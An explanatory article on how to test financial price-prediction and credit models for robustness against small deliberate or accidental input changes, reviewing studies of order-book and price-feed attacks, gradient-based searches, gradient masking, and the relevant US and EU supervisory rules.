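Some banks also run reverse stress tests, which start from a failure, such as running out of capital, and work backwards to events that could cause it. This search resembles an attack more than a fixed scenario does, but banks look for large, plausible events, so they would not normally consider a two-cent change in one price.

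Developers test strategies on synthetic price paths because history provides only one real path. In a block bootstrap, the developer cuts the price record into stretches of perhaps 20 days and joins randomly chosen stretches into new histories. A strategy that made money only because two events happened in a particular order will do badly on many of these histories.

These histories contain some price sequences that never occurred, but they keep most of the relationships in the original data. Models A and B, for example, read the same signal from two vendors. Each simulated day copies both vendors' values from one real day, so the values still match and the two models make the same trades in every simulated history. A simulator that gave each vendor its own errors would make the models trade differently, but a developer would probably build one only if they already suspected the problem.

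Noise injection is the closest of these checks to an adversarial test. The tester adds small random amounts to the inputs and runs the model again, which exposes a model that depends on the last digit of a price. It would also catch model B, which switches from buying to selling in one run out of four if each vendor's value of 0.8 moves up or down by 0.05 at random. With hundreds of inputs, however, noise would probably miss the combination of changes that shifts the output most, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

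### A test on Shanghai gold

Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, attacked models that had already gone through careful checks against leakage. The study used daily gold prices from the Shanghai Gold Exchange from September 2005 to August 2025. For each day, Ma turned the last 15 trading days into two grey-scale images of 256 × 256 pixels. One is a price chart with bars for trading volume. The other is a grid of 15 technical indicators, such as moving averages, over the same days, with brightness showing each value. A neural network reads one or both images and forecasts whether gold will close higher the next day.

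Ma split the record into 30-day blocks in date order, using 70% of the blocks for training, 15% for choosing the final version of each network and the latest 15% for testing. An embargo of at least 20 trading days separated the three parts. The main results use only days followed by a price move of at least 0.6%, which left 279 test days. Ma trained each network eight times from different random starting points and averaged the MCC.

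The attack used full access to the network and the actual direction of gold's price move. It changed the pixels in ten small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. Under the smallest limit, no pixel could change by more than a quarter of one grey level, on a 256-level scale from black to white. The table gives the MCC for some of the networks Ma tested.

| Network | Images it reads | Image attacked | No attack | Quarter of a grey level | One grey level |
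|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Indicators | Indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| Small network | Indicators | Indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
| Small network, late fusion | Both | Indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Small network, late fusion | Both | Chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Small network, late fusion | Both | Both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | Both | Indicators | 0.095 | −0.959 | −1.000 |

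Ma adapted ResNet-18, an image network already trained on photographs, to the gold images. If rises and falls were about equally common, the smallest attack lowered the network's accuracy on the indicator images from roughly 54% to nearly zero.

Before the attack, the scores of ResNet-18 and the small network that read the same indicator images differed by 0.003, far less than either score varied between training runs. A developer would have had no reason to prefer either network based on these scores, yet the smallest attack lowered the small network's MCC by 0.055 and ResNet-18's by 1.081.

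In late fusion, separate networks process the two images and a final layer combines their outputs. When the attack could change only the indicators, the small late-fusion network's score fell slightly, from 0.121 to 0.113. The network was more vulnerable to attacks on the chart, and late fusion did little for ResNet-18, which still fell to −0.959. Fusion alone therefore cannot explain the contrast. Ma repeated the tests on days with moves of at least 0.8% and found the same pattern, with ResNet-18 falling from 0.108 to −1.000 and the small late-fusion network from 0.103 to 0.099.

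The clean scores are weak. Over 279 days, the MCC of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 0.06, so 0.082 is hard to distinguish from luck. Averaging eight training runs does not help much, because all eight are tested on the same days. Ma also chose the 0.6% threshold after comparing clean scores at six thresholds, which is the kind of selection that the deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for. A drop of more than 1 in MCC is much too large to be chance. But the models tested had little or no proven skill, and a profitable model might rely on sturdier patterns.

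Choosing days by the size of the next move also makes the test unlike trading, because traders don't know that move in advance. This filter removed 59% of the days. Without it, the average MCC across Ma's neural networks was −0.002, so they had no predictive skill for an attack to reduce.

The budget is the most serious limit for anyone worried about manipulation, because a trader can influence the price of gold but cannot set individual pixels. One price change would alter several indicators together and carry over into later days. Each cell in a genuine indicator image is a block of about 17 × 17 pixels with the same brightness, whereas the attack could change every pixel separately. The image files also store only whole grey levels, so saving an image after the smallest attack would round the changes away. Ma therefore describes the attack as a stress test of the image representation and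 does not claim that it is realistic.

Ma does not report a run with random pixel changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing the direction of the changes. The study is still good evidence that an embargo and a date-ordered split do not screen out fragile models. Testing whether anyone could exploit such a model in the market requires changing prices or orders rather than pixels.

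### What supervisors require

For 15 years, the main US guidance on validating bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked banks for back-testing and, separately, where appropriate, for sensitivity analysis, which checks how small changes in inputs affect a model's output. It said that unexpectedly large effects "can indicate an unstable model". It also recommended changing several inputs at once, and treated tests with extreme values as a further exercise.

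That is close to a robustness test, and a validator could have used it to justify one. Moving the two vendors' values in opposite directions would have exposed model B's weakness. But the guidance did not call for finding the most harmful combination, so a bank could try a few changes, find nothing alarming, and still comply.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance, which had recommended sensitivity analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists out-of-sample testing, back-testing and outlier analysis among the possible checks but does not mention sensitivity analysis, though banks may still use it.

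The new text is also looser and narrower. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank just for not following it, although they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a bank's trading agent built on a language model. It does cover conventional statistical models and other AI models, which would include a credit-scoring network. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including those they left out. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

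The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets binding rules for trading algorithms in the European Union. Before deploying an algorithm that leads to orders, an investment firm must have a test method that ensures the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and continues to work in stressed markets. A supervisor could read the first requirement as covering decisions that flip after a tiny input change, but the regulation does not mention such changes. Its testing requirements do not cover algorithms that only recommend trades for a person to carry out.

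The tests that RTS 6 specifies check whether a firm's systems can handle heavy load. Once a year, the firm must run its systems with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. A few orders placed to mislead a model would hardly affect these totals, so the tests do not show whether the model can be misled.

The European Commission also requires yearly penetration tests, which simulate cyber-attacks on the firm's computers. Someone can alter a public headline or place a misleading order without breaking into those computers. Firms must also watch for market manipulation, but this duty concerns trading by the firm and its clients, not attempts by outsiders to mislead its models. The required limits on order sizes and positions are more useful here because they can reduce a fragile model's losses, though they cannot reveal that the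 model is fragile.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on algorithmic trading in February to make supervision more consistent between member states. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that it is not binding. According to the law firm Linklaters, ESMA warns that small changes can build up, untested, into a material change in a model's output. These appear to be successive updates to the model, not the small input changes used in an adversarial test. Linklaters adds that supervisors should look at how firms consider AI in their yearly validation under RTS 6.

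Of the rules compared here, only the EU's AI Act names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. A good backtest would not be enough to show that a system meets these requirements.

Article 15 covers only part of finance. The act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud and does not include models that score companies. According to Linklaters, AI-based algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use either, so Article 15 does not apply to a price-prediction model or a trading agent.

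Article 15 does not yet apply to credit models either. The requirements for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A private lender's model already in service by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A fragile credit model could therefore remain in use for years without having to meet Article 15.

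The delay happened partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Article 15 itself sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and neither do the American guidance or RTS 6. For now, a firm that wants to test a model has to decide for itself which inputs to change and by how much.

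## Choosing which input changes to test

An outsider can affect some of a model's inputs but not others. Anyone with a brokerage account can add orders to an order book, but a lender's record of past repayments changes only if someone breaks into its database or an employee makes a mistake. A test plan therefore begins with a list of the model's inputs and the people who could change each one. This list is part of the threat model, which also covers what those people know, what they want to achieve and how much they can change the inputs (the perturbation budget). Testers who make different choices about these can report very different robust accuracies for the same model.

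### Orders, data feeds, news and application forms

In an order book, traders can add orders and cancel their own, but they cannot remove anyone else's. Goldblum and colleagues followed this rule in their test. Their attacker could only add whole numbers of shares at the ten best buy and sell prices, and could not alter the prices.

Spoofers make such changes by hand. A spoofer who wants to sell might place large buy orders slightly below the best price. Other traders mistake these for real demand and bid more. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the buy orders. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) explain that spoofers rarely use the best price, because someone might fill the order. They trained a neural network on cryptocurrency orders to predict how a new order shifts the next price move, and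 estimated that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market, whether or not anyone meant them to. They also found that an order's effect depends on its distance from the best price, so a test should specify that distance.

US law on futures and other derivatives defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", as quoted in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets*. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit rejected the argument that this law is too vague to enforce. Other statutes cover spoofing in shares. In every case the authorities must prove that the trader intended to cancel, according to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*. Honest traders also cancel orders, so the order book alone is not enough to prove intent.

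Spoofing continues despite the ban. In June, a day trader pleaded guilty over a spoofing scheme that made $1.3 million (Price, 2026, *California Trader Admits To $1.3M Securities Spoofing Scheme*). In August, another trader agreed to settle claims that he had spoofed for four years and made more than $1.1 million (Price, 2026, *Nev. Trader To Pay SEC $1.5M To End Spoofing Claims*).

An attacker who can alter the data on its way to the model does not need to place orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes three such attacks. A hacker might intercept and change the prices that a broker sends to one trading system, a dishonest broker might change the prices it sends to its clients, or a hacker might change them at the broker without its knowledge. These attackers can move a price up or down, and the main limit on the size of the change is the risk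 that someone notices.

These scenarios are hypothetical, but false news has moved real markets. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A Washington Post headline cited by Nehemya and colleagues put the fall at $136 billion. The episode does not show how much of the selling came from automated systems.

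In a smaller case, a former congressman agreed in July 2026 to pay $35,000 to settle charges brought by the US derivatives regulator, without admitting wrongdoing. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026), the regulator found that he had traded contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plans. A test of a model that reads news or social media should therefore include entirely false posts as well as altered versions of real ones.

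Loan applicants supply some of a credit model's inputs themselves, such as their income and job. They can't enter their own credit history, but they can change it slowly, for instance by paying off a card. For payment fraud, Zeng and colleagues mention changes to amounts, merchant codes and times. A company that falsifies one figure in its accounts usually has to change others to match, and the tester should apply such consistency rules to every altered input.

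### What the outsider knows and wants

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their basic attack assumes an impossibly well-informed attacker. The attacker knows the model's weights and whether the price is about to rise or fall. The attacker can also use data from the end of a one-minute window to choose an order for the start of that window.

A tester can remove these advantages by computing the perturbation on a substitute model, which doesn't require knowing the weights, and by using a universal perturbation, which doesn't require knowing future data. Nehemya and colleagues computed their universal perturbation from 120 samples of price data from three trading days, then applied it to data from the following six weeks.

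Starting with a well-informed attacker is best because it usually gives the lowest estimate of robust accuracy, and therefore the one closest to the true figure. Restricting the attacker's knowledge then shows how much of the weakness a real outsider could exploit.

The attacker's aim also affects the result. Robust accuracy counts any wrong answer, but a manipulator who wants to sell shares needs the model to forecast a rise and buy. Suppose a test has 100 rises and 100 falls, and a perturbation makes the model forecast a rise every time. The attacker has succeeded on all 200 inputs, yet the model's accuracy is still 50%. Someone who looked only at accuracy could underestimate the attacker's control.

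Success rates for attacks that aim for a chosen output are also hard to compare between studies. Nehemya and colleagues count every input on which the model gives the chosen output, even if it would have done so without the attack. If the chosen output is a rise, and the model already forecasts a rise half the time, the success rate is 50% before any attack. Goldblum and colleagues count only inputs that the model originally classified correctly as something else, so their rate is zero before any attack. A report should give the rate both with and without the attack.

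### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose the buy and sell orders for a $9 stock total 200,000 shares, and a trader adds an order to buy 2,000 shares at $8.97, three cents below the best price. One of the model's inputs is the number of shares that buyers want at that distance from the best price. It averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of 400. The table gives the order's size in five different units.

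| Unit | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Capital needed if the order fills | $17,940 |
| Trading cost if the trader cancels it unfilled | $0, apart from any fees |
| Share of the order book | 1% |
| Change in the best price | 0% |
| Change in the model's input | 5 standard deviations |

A budget based on price would allow this order at any size, but a filter that rejects inputs more than three standard deviations from their average would block it.

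The attacks of Goldblum and colleagues show similar differences. For one of their networks, the average successful attack on Ford shares needed about $24,000 of capital and made up 0.4% of the order book. Nvidia had a much higher share price and a thinner book, and the average successful attack on the same type of network needed about twice the capital ($50,000) but made up six times the share of the book (2.4%).

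The average trading cost was below $1 for every stock and model, because few orders filled within a minute and the gains and losses on filled orders roughly cancelled out. The average excludes fees and does not show the risk of a single attack. If the whole $24,000 order filled and the price then fell by 1%, the attacker would lose $240. Goldblum and colleagues therefore limited attacks by the capital they required, with a maximum of $100,000.

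Limiting changes to a percentage of the price suits tests of a corrupted data feed, where the attacker does not have to trade. Nehemya and colleagues used a limit of about 0.02%. The changes averaged 27 cents on shares costing around $1,100 and less than 4 cents on shares costing around $141. On a $9 share, 0.02% is less than a fifth of a cent. US exchanges quote most shares in whole cents, so a corrupted feed could contain a change that small, but an order could not produce it.

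The same 0.02% change may be ordinary for one asset and extreme for another. If a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, its one-minute returns have a standard deviation of about 0.076%, assuming a trading day has 390 minutes with independent returns. A change of 0.02% is then about a quarter of a standard deviation. For a short-term bond fund with a daily standard deviation of 0.1%, the same change is about four standard deviations and would stand out.

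Moving the real price by 0.02% is also much more expensive than altering a copy of it. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give a formula, known as the square-root law, for the average effect of a large order that a trader splits into small pieces:

Expected price move = σ × Y × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the day's trading volume and Y a constant of about 0.5. For the stock with a volatility of 1.5%, a move of 0.02% requires an order equal to about 0.07% of daily volume. If $1 billion of the stock trades each day, the attacker must buy about $700,000 worth. Doubling the move requires an order four times as large.

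Credit models need a different approach because their inputs have such different scales. Suppose the standard deviation is $40,000 for applicants' incomes and 0.5 for their numbers of late payments. A limit of half a standard deviation would let income change by $20,000, which is large, and the number of late payments change by 0.25, which is impossible. Zeng and colleagues describe research on fraud models that instead limits how many fields can change. A lender could limit both the number and size of changes by letting the test alter at most two self-reported fields, and income by no more than 10%.

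The budget should be measured by what limits the attacker, such as capital for orders or the risk of detection for a data feed. The report should also convert the budget into the other units, so that a reader can judge whether a "small" change is small.

### When the change alters the right answer

In image recognition, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels are changed. In markets, however, a real order can move the price that the model forecasts. If someone buys heavily and the model switches from forecasting a fall to forecasting a rise, the new forecast may be correct.

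Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*. They trained a neural network on Nasdaq data for seven stocks to forecast whether the average price over the next 100 order-book messages would be higher, lower or about the same. They then grouped 9.8 million real events from later data, such as trades, new orders and cancellations, by type and size. In 35 of 36 groups, the average forecast after the event pointed in the same direction as the average price move that followed. The comparison left out groups where either figure was close to zero.

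The agreement is much weaker for single events. Adding the network's estimate of an event's impact to a statistical model of later price moves raised the share of variation explained from 3.75% to 3.78%. Linna and colleagues also do not claim that the events caused the moves. Traders often buy because they have reason to expect a rise, so the price might have risen without their order. A manipulator's order is not based on any such reason, so the price may move less after it than the model predicts. The change in the forecast could then be partly right but too large.

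A test therefore needs a definition of a wrong answer that fits the type of change. The simplest case is a corrupted copy of the data. If only one firm receives a false price, or a headline with some letters replaced by look-alikes, the market is unaffected, so the recorded outcome is still the right answer and any forecast that disagrees with it is wrong. This no longer holds if the same false data reach many traders. Nehemya and colleagues point out that a compromised broker could mislead many trading systems at once, and their combined orders might move the price.

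For real orders, the tester can keep the recorded outcome only where the orders were too small to change it. Suppose a model forecasts a "rise" when it expects the price to go up by more than 0.05%, and the test orders could move the price by at most 0.01%. If the recorded move was 0.12%, the outcome would have been a rise with or without the orders, so a forecast of a fall is an error. If the recorded move was 0.055%, the orders might have changed the outcome, so the tester should report that case separately. Goldblum and colleagues kept the recorded outcome for every input. Their models forecast an average of the prices in the order book, weighted by the number of shares at each price, so any test orders still in the book ten seconds later would have affected the outcome directly.

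A simulator that reacts to orders could estimate the new outcome. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five neural networks that generate artificial order-book messages for five Nasdaq stocks. They added the same series of orders in two runs. The orders filled as usual in both runs, but the network received them as input and could react to them in only one. Comparing the price moves in the two runs separates the simulated traders' reaction from the mechanical effect of the orders.

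These simulators are not yet reliable enough to determine what the right forecast would have been. Their price moves grew faster with order size than those in real markets, and did not fade once the orders stopped. In real markets, about half of the move eventually disappears. A tester who relied on these simulators might accept a bad forecast as correct because the simulated price stayed too high for too long.

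When other people believe a false story, whether a model is right to react to it depends on the time horizon. A model that switched its one-minute forecast from a rise to a fall when the false Associated Press tweet appeared would probably have been right. A fund that sold at the bottom and bought back after the recovery would have lost money. The tester should therefore measure profit or loss at a fixed time after the correction as well as at the model's usual horizon. This requires assuming a price path, such as a sharp fall followed by a full recovery, because historical prices contain no reaction to a story that nobody published.

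In lending, a false statement about income does not make an applicant more able to repay, so the recorded outcome still applies. But paying off a credit card before applying may lower the risk, so a more favourable decision is not necessarily an error. Lenders do not know whether rejected applicants would have defaulted. For these applicants, the tester can count a failure when the model rejects the true form but approves the false one.

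### Producing the change by trading

Even a correctly measured perturbation may be impossible to create with real orders. Miot examined this problem in *Adversarial trading*, using a simulated market with 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker raised its prices when buy orders outnumbered sell orders and lowered them when sell orders outnumbered buy orders.

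The attacker did not know this rule. It used the public order book to train a simple model of the next price move, then calculated which changes to the book would mislead that model. Some of these changes were impossible, such as removing other traders' orders. The attacker ignored changes to prices and turned the rest into orders for one lot each, the smallest unit in the simulation. If the calculated change was fewer buy orders at some level, for example, the attacker placed a sell order instead. For comparison, Miot ran the same simulation with a trader who chose between buying and selling at random.

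The random orders reduced the market maker's average profit to 71% of its normal level, and the adversarial orders reduced it to 67%. The medians were 95% and 92%. Most of the damage therefore came from adding orders, not from how the attacker chose them. Adversarial changes had a much larger advantage over random ones when Miot applied them directly to the simple model's inputs, so much of their effect was probably lost in the conversion to orders. The attacker also lost an average of about 50,000 in the simulation's currency, while the investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

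A spoofer did make money in another simulated market. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes 1,160 simulated trading days with 1,010 ordinary traders, ten of whom predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders. Spoofing harmed those ten and indirectly helped the others, presumably because the ten could no longer exploit them. Larger spoof orders did more harm, up to a limit. Both simulations suggest that traders can produce misleading inputs. But the victims in each followed a simple rule based on the order book, so the results are weak evidence about how much a spoofer could earn against a real trading model.

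### Is the attacker realistic?

A trader who wanted to exploit a rival's model would face serious obstacles. The model is secret, its owner may retrain it at any time, and the market changes constantly. Exchanges and regulators also look for manipulation, and traders they catch may face fines or prison.

The experiments support some of these doubts. The fixed perturbations of Nehemya and colleagues generally became less effective over the six weeks, and they worked worst during a week of sharp market falls. They transferred well between three types of neural network, but the researchers think this is probably because the three shared the code that prepares their inputs. A secret model built by another firm would probably be harder to fool. This study and the one by Goldblum and colleagues both used recorded data, so neither proves that such an attack would work in a live market.

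Surveillance and the law are less reassuring. The law does not deter accidents, and if the claims in the August settlement are correct, one trader spoofed for four years. Regulators also look mainly for suspicious orders, and they could mistake a price altered by 0.02% in a data feed for a routine error.

Inputs can change by accident, which is the main reason to run the test even if an attack is unlikely. Goldblum and colleagues propose their attacks partly to check a model's reliability before deployment or after a major market event. Model B puts large opposing weights on two vendors' data, so a late update from one vendor would be enough to reverse a trade.

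Some perturbations reveal more than others about a model's everyday reliability. A late update will happen sooner or later, and it changes one input, or several in a predictable way. A perturbation that needs exactly the right change in each of 6,000 order-book values will almost never arise by chance. If a model fails only under such a perturbation, the failure reveals little about its everyday reliability, though it is a concern if someone could create the perturbation deliberately.

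The tester should therefore report results separately for the well-informed attacker, a realistic outsider, and changes that could happen by accident. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 56% to 20% against the well-informed attacker but only to 55% in the other two tests. The model has a weakness, but there is no sign yet that outsiders or ordinary accidents would trigger it. If the accident test instead showed that a late update from one vendor cut accuracy to 30%, the owner would have an urgent problem even without an attacker.

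All these tests should use recorded or simulated data. Placing test orders on a live exchange while intending to cancel them could be illegal spoofing.

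## Testing models that predict prices

The inputs of a price model are numbers that a tester can alter by exact amounts, and the record gives the outcome of every forecast. Once the tester has chosen a threat model and a budget, the test has six steps:

1. Score the model on unaltered data from outside its training period, and keep every forecast as well as the average.
2. Add random changes of the permitted size to the same inputs and score the model again. This is the random-noise baseline.
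3. For each input that the model got right, search for the permitted change that does the most harm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at several budgets, from one that should have no effect to one so large that almost any model should fail.
5. Compute harmful changes on other models and apply them to this one.
6. Check that the search in step 3 was strong enough to find harmful changes where they exist.

A model that does badly in step 2 is sensitive to any disturbance, including ordinary data errors. A model that does well in step 2 but badly in step 3 has a weakness that only deliberately chosen changes are likely to expose.

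The number of random draws in step 2 greatly affects the result. Suppose a random change flips each forecast 2% of the time. With one draw per input, the tester reports that 2% of forecasts flipped. If the tester instead makes 100 draws per input and counts a failure whenever any draw flips the forecast, the figure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The second calculation is a crude search for the worst case, so it belongs in step 3.

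### Searching with gradients

Random search is very inefficient when a model has thousands of inputs. For a neural network, the tester can instead calculate how much the model's error would grow if each input rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The tester moves every input a little in its harmful direction, recalculates the slopes at the new point and repeats:

New δ = clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ))

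Here x is the recorded input, δ the perturbation so far and α the step size. The loss grows as the forecast gets worse. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and clip reduces any change larger than the budget ε to ε. This method is usually called projected gradient descent, although it moves towards a larger error.

The search needs only one step on model B, which puts large opposing weights on two vendors' copies of one signal. If the right answer is a rise, the loss grows as the score falls, so the search lowers the first input and raises the second, the same change that made model B sell. In a deeper network, the slopes change as the inputs change, so the search takes many small steps.

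The tester doesn't always have a right answer to measure the error against. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used each model's original forecast as the reference and searched for the change to the input that moved the new forecast furthest from it. This measures instability, whether or not the original forecast was accurate.

### Orders added to Nasdaq order books

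Goldblum and colleagues carried out most of these steps on Ford, General Electric (GE) and Nvidia stock. They used Nasdaq order books from September and October 2019 and kept only the first hour of each trading day. They had one month of data for each stock and used 16 days for training and the last four for testing.

The researchers reduced each snapshot of the order book to a single number, the share-weighted average of the ten best buy and ten best sell prices. A model took 6,000 of these averages, covering one minute, as input and predicted whether the average would be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later. Random guessing would have been correct 33.3% of the time.

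For each stock, the researchers trained a linear classifier, a plain neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, which reads a series in order and carries a memory from one step to the next. The gradient search took up to 200 steps per input, stopping when the forecast became wrong or the added orders needed more than $100,000 of capital. The random orders had budgets above $2 million.

| Stock | Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Change with random orders | Change with optimised orders | Average capital, optimised orders |
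|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Plain network | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| GE | Linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| GE | Plain network | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
| GE | LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
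| Nvidia | Plain network | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the capital is an average over successful attacks. Optimised orders cut the plain network's accuracy on Ford to 7.22%, flipping four out of five of its correct forecasts while using about one-eightieth of the capital that the random orders used. The linear model was less accurate on unaltered data but kept more of its accuracy under attack.

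Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise, but the evidence is weaker for the plain network. Its accuracy on Ford was only 3.2 points above chance, so a loss of 3.44 points erased its whole advantage. Accuracy could hardly have fallen further, because random guessing would still be right a third of the time. The random orders were also very large, perhaps a third of the order book if their share of the book grows in proportion to capital. A better baseline would use the same budget as the search and count how many forecasts changed, which is why step 1 keeps every forecast.

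The accuracy on unaltered data is also less certain than Goldblum and colleagues' standard error of about 0.5 points suggests. They base that figure on 10,000 one-minute samples, but the test data cover one hour on each of four days, or only 240 separate minutes, so the samples overlap heavily. Treating the data as 240 independent cases would give a standard error of about 3 points, and treating them as 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes would give 1.3. The models' advantage over chance may therefore be partly luck, but the 29-point fall is too large for luck to explain.

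The attack almost failed on Nvidia. A share cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, so the $100,000 limit covered roughly 560 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Orders also had to be for whole shares, while a gradient search works with fractions and rounds them at the end. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that forecasts for expensive, thinly traded stocks are more robust in general. Rounding could also have made the search less effective. A search that used whole shares from the start would help distinguish between these explanations.

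This first attack requires knowing the model's weights and future data, which no outside trader does. Goldblum and colleagues did without both in a further test on Ford. They used training data to compute one fixed pattern of orders designed to produce a chosen forecast, then applied it to new data and to other models. The table shows the share of forecasts that switched to the chosen class, among inputs the model had correctly assigned to another class.

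| Pattern computed on | Linear model | Plain network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 23.75% | 31.21% |
| Plain network | 11.90% | 36.10% | 40.46% |

The patterns averaged about 1% of the order book. A pattern computed without a size penalty made up 3.8% of the book and fooled one model on 157 of 341 inputs. Adding the penalty cut its size to 0.9%, and it still fooled the model on 123. The successful patterns were simple. To make a model forecast a fall, for example, they made the weighted average appear to have downward momentum.

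### When the search fails

On Ford, the LSTM lost the least accuracy in the gradient search, yet it was the easiest model to fool with patterns computed on other models, without the LSTM's gradient. Goldblum and colleagues infer that the LSTM was masking its gradient.

In gradient masking, a model looks robust only because its gradients don't lead the search to the harmful changes. The changes still exist, and another method may find them. The fixed patterns were larger than the changes the search had found, so the two LSTM results don't compare changes of the same size. They do show that the gradient search greatly overstated the model's robustness.

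Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case when they tested six large forecasting models on eight datasets covering subjects such as electricity, weather and births, though not asset prices. They searched in two ways for input changes that made the forecasts worse. One search used gradients. The other, SimBA, only ran the model on altered inputs and kept the changes that worsened the forecast.

On a model called TimeMoE, the gradient search raised the forecast error by about 31% on average, and SimBA raised it by about 77%. SimBA raised the error more on all eight datasets, although it had less information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient search struggled because TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its components, and switching between them disrupts the slopes. On another model, TimesFM, the gradient search did far more damage than SimBA, so a tester needs both kinds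 of search.

Rounding can also mask a gradient. If a model rounds prices to whole cents before using them, a tiny price change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but a change of a full cent may still flip the forecast. Extreme confidence has a similar effect. Suppose a model converts a score of 20 into a probability of a rise using 1 / (1 + e⁻²⁰). The result is so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1. The computed loss and its gradient are then zero, so the search never starts. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read marks on ballots, traced zero gradients to this kind of numerical problem and overcame them with a different loss. A tester of price models can run the search on the raw score instead of the probability.

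The simplest check for a weak search is to give it more steps. In *MemLoss* (2025), increasing the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered an image model's robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%. A drop to 30% would have shown that the 40-step search was too weak. But the figure also stays steady when a search is stuck at a zero gradient, so this check can't rule out gradient masking.

Another way to check the search is to give it a very large budget. If the budget is big enough to turn today's input into a recorded input with a different forecast, a harmful change must exist, and a search that can't find one is too weak. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied a 400-step search with a large budget to several image defences. All but one failed, and the paper attributes that one's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

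The tester can also check the gradient directly by moving the inputs slightly in a random direction and comparing the measured change in the loss with the change predicted by the gradient. *DRIFT* (2025) did this in ten random directions per image with three step sizes, and found only small differences. Robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget still permits every smaller change. Such a rise was another warning sign in *Busting the Paper Ballot*.

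Passing all these checks makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, researchers still have no single procedure for handling masking in every kind of system.

### A fixed change to a price feed

Nehemya and colleagues altered price data on its way to the model, without placing any orders. Their three neural networks took 25 minutes of a stock's prices and trading volumes as input and forecast whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. On test data from January and February 2018, the networks were right 65.6% to 68.3% of the time.

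This accuracy is surprisingly high. If trades were independent and equal in size, a hit rate of 66% on 78 five-minute trades a day would give a Sharpe ratio of about 47 before costs, which no real fund approaches. The forecasts were probably much harder to turn into profit than their accuracy suggests, but the test still shows how easily an attacker can steer such networks.

For each of five stocks and each network, the researchers computed one fixed change to the input, designed to make the network forecast a rise. These changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price. With them added, the networks forecast a rise on more than 92% of inputs on average. Random changes of the same size altered the percentage of rise forecasts by no more than two percentage points on average.

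About half of the forecasts were rises before the attack, compared with 92% after it. Each test set contained 100 actual rises and 100 actual falls. A network that is right two-thirds of the time in both groups forecasts a rise for about 67 of the rises and 33 of the falls, or 100 of the 200 inputs. The increase to 92% means the attack turned roughly 84% of the forecasts of a fall into forecasts of a rise, assuming none changed the other way.

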